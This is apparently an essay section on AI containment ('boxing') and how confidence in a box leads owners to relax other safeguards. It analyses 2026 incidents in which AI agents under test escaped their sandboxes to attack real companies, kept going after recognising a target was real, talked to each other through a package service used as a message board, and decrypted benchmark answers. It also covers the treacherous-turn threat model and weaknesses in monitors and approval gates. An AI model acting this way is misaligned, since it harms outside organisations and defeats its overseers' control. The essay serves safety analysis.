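| OpenAI's training run in September | A network service that passed requests outside | The agent could not have questioned the chatbot |
| OpenAI's red-teaming | Services for metrics, logging and authentication | No internet route would have existed, but shared hardware could still have carried messages between machines |

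This indirect evidence favours physical boxing in one respect. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly found flaws in software that many companies use before its owners did, so the argument for removing cables no longer depends on a hypothetical future system.

But these cases did not test the weaknesses specific to an air gap. No agent had to send a signal through a wall, get malicious data onto a drive or persuade a guard to connect a cable. A physical box that had faced the same agents for the same length of time would have provided far better evidence than a box nobody has attacked.

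The red-teaming result on shared hardware applies even inside a locked room. If the owners run two agents on one server and separate them only with software, disconnecting the server from the internet does not close the channel between the agents. The owners would have to give each agent its own machine and make sure the machines do not share storage, which the agents could also use to exchange messages.

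## How a box creates a false sense of security

In most of the failures of 2026, the people running the tests believed their box was working. That belief affected which monitors they ran, what they told the models and how they interpreted alarms. An unreliable box can therefore let something out and also make its owners less careful.

### Overconfidence and relaxed precautions

A box creates a false sense of security when its owners trust it more than its reliability justifies and relax other precautions because of that trust. Both conditions are necessary.

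Suppose that a company's existing safeguards miss 2% of an AI system's dangerous actions. Without a box, 2% of those actions cause harm. The company then adds a box, which it believes will let through only 1% of dangerous actions. If the box and the other safeguards fail independently, the share of dangerous actions that cause harm is:

| | The company keeps its other safeguards | The company drops its other safeguards |
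|---|---|---|
| The box lets through 1%, as the company believes | 0.02% | 1% |
| The box really lets through 10% | 0.2% | 10% |

In the bottom left cell, the company is overconfident about the box but still ten times safer than it was without one. In the top right cell, it has dropped its other safeguards but is right about the box, so its risk has halved. It is worse off than before only in the bottom right cell, where its risk is five times the original. The decision that led there looked sensible at the time, because the company expected its risk to fall from 2% to 1%.

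More generally, let f be the share of dangerous actions that the box lets through. Let m be the share that the other safeguards miss before the company relaxes them, and m′ the share they miss afterwards. The company would have been safer with no box if

f × m′ > m

If f is 10%, the other safeguards can become ten times worse before the box does more harm than good. An owner who believes f is 1% will think the safeguards can become a hundred times worse.

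### Assuming that the box works

The hacking tests that Irregular ran for several AI companies are the clearest examples of misplaced confidence. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

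All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve hidden information. As in Irregular's exercise with OpenAI's model, the prompt wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the mistake.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. | It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but did not stop. |
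| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used login details from one of them to enter more of a security company's systems. | It considered whether the internet was real, then decided that it was simulated. |
| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. | It concluded that the target was real and stopped. |

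The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July, the day after it began looking. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*, Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular. The error gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. Irregular replied that the cause was the same one Anthropic had already described, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox.

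Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used publicly exposed login details in the other two. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that, according to Google, the model did no damage and stopped after determining that the companies were real.

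Google said it had not announced the incidents earlier because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini did stop, which is good, but the box had already failed three times by then. A company that counts such a case as a success may not investigate why the model could reach the internet.

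Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the errors went unnoticed for so long. The firm usually checks whether a fictional company's name belongs to a real one, but this time missed a little-known website. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Automated monitors helped little because most of what a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack.

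It was also unclear who was responsible for checking. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. When that happens, each company can assume that the other has checked the connection.

The incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, so a person who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one. Testing the box directly would have been more reliable. Before each run, a program inside the test environment could have tried to contact an outside address. This would normally have revealed an open connection at the first attempt, whether or not a model ever used it. Anthropic lists checking every internet path beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring and a more thorough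 review of the logs.

Irregular maintains that the disclosures concern one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, objects that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. The shared cause is a further reason not to rely on a box, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all used the same contractor's setup, and one unchecked assumption could expose the public to all four companies' models.

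### Removing safeguards inside the box

Anthropic's case also shows the second part of the definition, relaxed precautions. Its models kept their safety training, but Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do, so it ran them without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. Confidence in the box had made this seem acceptable. Anthropic acknowledges that running models this way is safe only if the test is properly contained, and says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

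Much less is public about Meta's and Google's tests. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that its incident raised questions about how the company authorises reduced safeguards during testing. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell what precautions Meta gave up because of its misplaced confidence.

OpenAI made a similar trade before the attack on Hugging Face. Besides turning off its filters for ExploitGym, its hacking test, it left out auto-review, in which another model checks an agent's actions, and the instructions it uses in its products. When OpenAI later ran auto-review on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions.

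Removing safeguards inside a box is sometimes reasonable. Anthropic writes in its account of how it contains Claude that a tight perimeter "means you can relax oversight". Its example is a ready-made container in which Claude Code can work unattended, without asking the developer to approve each action. This removes little protection, because tired users were not examining those requests closely anyway. In the formula, m′ is only slightly larger than m, so even a mediocre box would be an improvement.

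A box can safely replace another safeguard only if it prevents the same harm. A container can stop an agent from deleting files elsewhere on the computer, but not from deleting the project inside the container. A developer who relies on approvals to protect the project still needs them, or a backup.

The owners also need evidence that the box can hold the system they plan to put in it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its new research model could find flaws the company did not know about. Even if a box held an earlier model, it may be a poor substitute for safeguards on a newer one.

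Finally, the owners should remove only the safeguards that would interfere with the task. A filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability, so they have to remove it. A monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff does not change the score, unless the model notices it and behaves differently. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off its filters during ExploitGym, but that reason did not apply to its monitors. It now requires monitoring of reasoning in all tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

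### Misreading warnings

People who believe that a box is sealed tend to look for another explanation when something odd happens. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and none led it to conclude that the box had failed. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Testing and training continued. |
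| 27 June | An alert led responders to a run of ExploitGym. Agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. |
| 4–7 July | The package service crashed. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. | They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' logins and blocked the flaws. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
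| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. |
| 19–20 July | An alert led staff to files that agents had stored outside the company, which contained Hugging Face logins. | They stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same logins. |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to get from the first observation to the right conclusion. On 17 July, it was still asking whether it was a victim of an attack that its own agents had carried out.

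The decision of 27 June is the most revealing, because the responders already knew about the message board and the route into the network. They had two weeks before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The report does not explain why staff let the run continue. Scanning a network is normal behaviour in a hacking test, so they may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working.

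In July, staff recognised a serious security breach but treated it as a fault in the package service. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the events meant for containment. Tests restarted before the people in charge realised that agents meant to be isolated were working together.

Poor communication could explain much of this without any overconfidence. One team knew about the message board in May and responders knew about it in June, but the leaders who handled the July breach did not recognize the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warnings as missed, though they look clearer in hindsight than they would have to a busy team. Poor communication and overconfidence are also hard to separate, because people are less likely to pass on a strange observation urgently if they think it happened inside a sealed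 box.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The restart rule may matter most, because fixing the known flaw after a breach restores the service but doesn't show that the box works. Before trusting the box again, its owners would also need to explain everything unusual they saw, including the agents' notes.

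### Approving requests without reading them

Many boxes rely on a person to decide what may pass. If that person approves almost everything, this check makes people more confident in the box without making it much safer. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of its permission requests, and that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each.

The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that people were careless, because a perfect reviewer would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. The more important number is the share of dangerous requests that people approve, which can't be worked out from the overall rate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a developer sees 50 a day. The developer will see a dangerous one about every 200 working days, and could approve everything in between without any bad result. After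 a long run of harmless requests, people come to think that reading them is a waste of time.

In Anthropic's data, experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it is working. This suggests that some of them now watch the agent's general direction instead of reviewing each request, which may be a better use of their attention. It works only if they notice problems in time, and Anthropic expects that to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

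A gate can also fail because the question comes too late. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several flaws in the program. Three of them let code from the folder run before the developer had answered, so refusing could come too late. Anthropic fixed this by making the program wait for the answer before it reads the project's settings.

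Owners can measure whether an approval gate works by planting requests that a reviewer should refuse. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted requests, the owners have some reason to rely on them. If reviewers catch only three, the owners know that approval is a formality, and can reduce the number of requests or replace the gate with a fixed rule.

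### Trusting good behaviour inside the box

Developers who test a system in a box may take a good record there as proof that the system is safe outside it.

Bostrom called the extreme version of this problem the treacherous turn. An AI system whose goals conflict with its owners' may behave well while it is weak, because they would otherwise restrict it or shut it down. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it acts on its real goals. Until then, it would look the same as a safe system to anyone observing it. Bostrom concluded that watching a system in a sandbox until it seems trustworthy does not reliably establish that it is safe.

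A short calculation shows how much the problem weakens the evidence. Let u be the probability, before testing, that a system is unsafe, and let q be the probability that an unsafe system would get through every test without misbehaving. If a safe system never misbehaves, then after a clean record

P(unsafe) = (u × q) / (u × q + 1 − u)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe, and that an unsafe system that cannot recognise a test misbehaves in 1% of runs. It would get through 500 runs cleanly with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so a clean record reduces the chance that the system is unsafe from 10% to about 0.07%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that an unsafe system would recognise every test and behave well. An unsafe system would then pass all 500 runs with probability slightly over 50%, and the chance that the system is unsafe would still be about 5% after a clean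 record. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Current models can sometimes recognise a test. Anthropic reports that a Claude model worked out, unprompted, which published benchmark it was taking and used this knowledge to decrypt the answers. This is evidence of the ability that a treacherous turn requires, but not of the hidden goals, since the model was trying to get a high score.

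In some of the incidents at Irregular, models did harm partly because they thought they were being tested. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026, and published the package. A model that behaves badly whenever it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous outside one too, since that belief can be wrong. A developer who dismisses bad behaviour in a box on the grounds that the model knew it was only a test would miss this danger.

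### How the two kinds of box invite these errors

| Error | Physical box | Informational box |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that it works | Staff can see that no cable is attached, but may overlook a phone, a drive or a radio inside a component. | One change to a setting can open it without any visible sign. |
| Removing safeguards inside | The missing connection makes other safeguards seem unnecessary, and cuts the machine off from central monitoring. | The owners may count the software wall as equal to an air gap. |
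| Misreading warnings | Few warnings reach anyone outside the room, so staff may take silence for safety. | Frequent alarms make a real breach look like a routine fault. |
| Approving without reading | Searches of bags and drives become a ritual. | An agent can ask for permission dozens of times a day. |
| Trusting good behaviour | Months without an incident may only mean that the system had no opportunity. | A system may behave well because it recognises the test environment. |

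Informational boxes are easier to trust too much because they change so often. OpenAI's technical report warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open a gap. A check made on Monday may therefore be out of date by Friday. An inspection of a locked room stays valid for longer because its walls change far more slowly.

Physical boxes are more likely to make people complacent about other safeguards. "It has no internet connection" is simple and usually true, but people can easily take it to mean "it cannot do any harm". The Natanz plant had a real air gap, and Stuxnet still reached its control systems. Owners who stop checking a machine's answers because it is isolated are also giving up a precaution that isolation does not replace.

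### Risk compensation

Safety researchers have for decades studied a similar effect called risk compensation, in which people take more risks when they feel better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers responded by driving less carefully.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl later studied a Munich taxi company where some cars had anti-lock brakes, which help a driver keep control when braking hard, and the rest had ordinary brakes. Over three years, the two groups had accidents at about the same rate. Observers who rode as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively.

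Other safety measures have kept most of their benefit. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that wearing seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that drivers became less careful. People seem to take more risks when they notice the protection and can gain something by doing so. Better brakes let a driver arrive sooner, for example, while a seat belt offers no such gain.

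By this reasoning, AI boxes resemble the brakes, because developers know that the box is there and gain speed and better measurements by giving up other safeguards. But no study seems to have measured this effect for AI, so its size is unknown. The incidents of 2026 show that companies ran unreliable boxes with fewer safeguards, but they don't show how those companies would have behaved with a weaker box or none.

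Anthropic's description of its own practice fits the pattern. It divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage has grown because the company gives its agents more access. Anthropic says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. If the likelihood falls by half and the damage doubles, the expected harm stays the same. This may still be worthwhile because the company gets more work done, but the safeguards have then increased productivity without reducing the expected harm.

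Researchers could test this effect with a fairly simple experiment. They could give two groups of reviewers the same records of an agent's work and tell only one group that the agent had run in a sealed environment. If that group reported fewer of the problems in the records, the difference would measure how much believing that an agent was boxed reduces vigilance.

### What would justify trusting a box

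A box is meant to let people do something that would otherwise be too dangerous, such as testing how well a new model can hack. If the owners would take exactly the same precautions without it, they have paid only for a backup. A box is therefore supposed to let them relax some precautions, and they can avoid a false sense of security by matching their trust in the box to the evidence that it works.

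Evidence that a box works has to come from attempts to break it, repeated whenever something changes. Irregular now says that testers should revalidate an evaluation before every run, since someone could register a website under a fictional company's name at any time. OpenAI's technical report recommends that organisations continually use their own AI agents to attack their security boundaries. Both practices are better than one thorough inspection at the start, though the attackers need to be at least as capable as the system the box is meant to contain.

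Someone also has to be clearly responsible for these checks. After its review, Anthropic decided to treat the repairs as entirely its own responsibility, even though Irregular had run the environment. If both companies did this, they would duplicate some work, but neither would skip a check because it assumed the other had done it.

The number of test runs limits how confident the owners can be in a box. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and they have to watch each run closely enough to notice one. Few boxes will have such a record before a new model arrives and makes the old runs less relevant. If the owners have seen no failure in 2,000 runs, they can claim with the same confidence that the box fails in fewer than about one run in 670. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a failure could do.

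Finally, the owners should write down what the box does not cover. A useful statement would list the connections they have closed and those still open, the most capable model that has attacked the box, and the date of the last test. It would also list the safeguards that staff must leave on and the events that should make them stop relying on the box. Anthropic's statement for the tests at Irregular was much shorter, just a line in the prompt telling Claude that it had no internet access. Nobody had checked whether this was true, and both the staff and the models acted on it.
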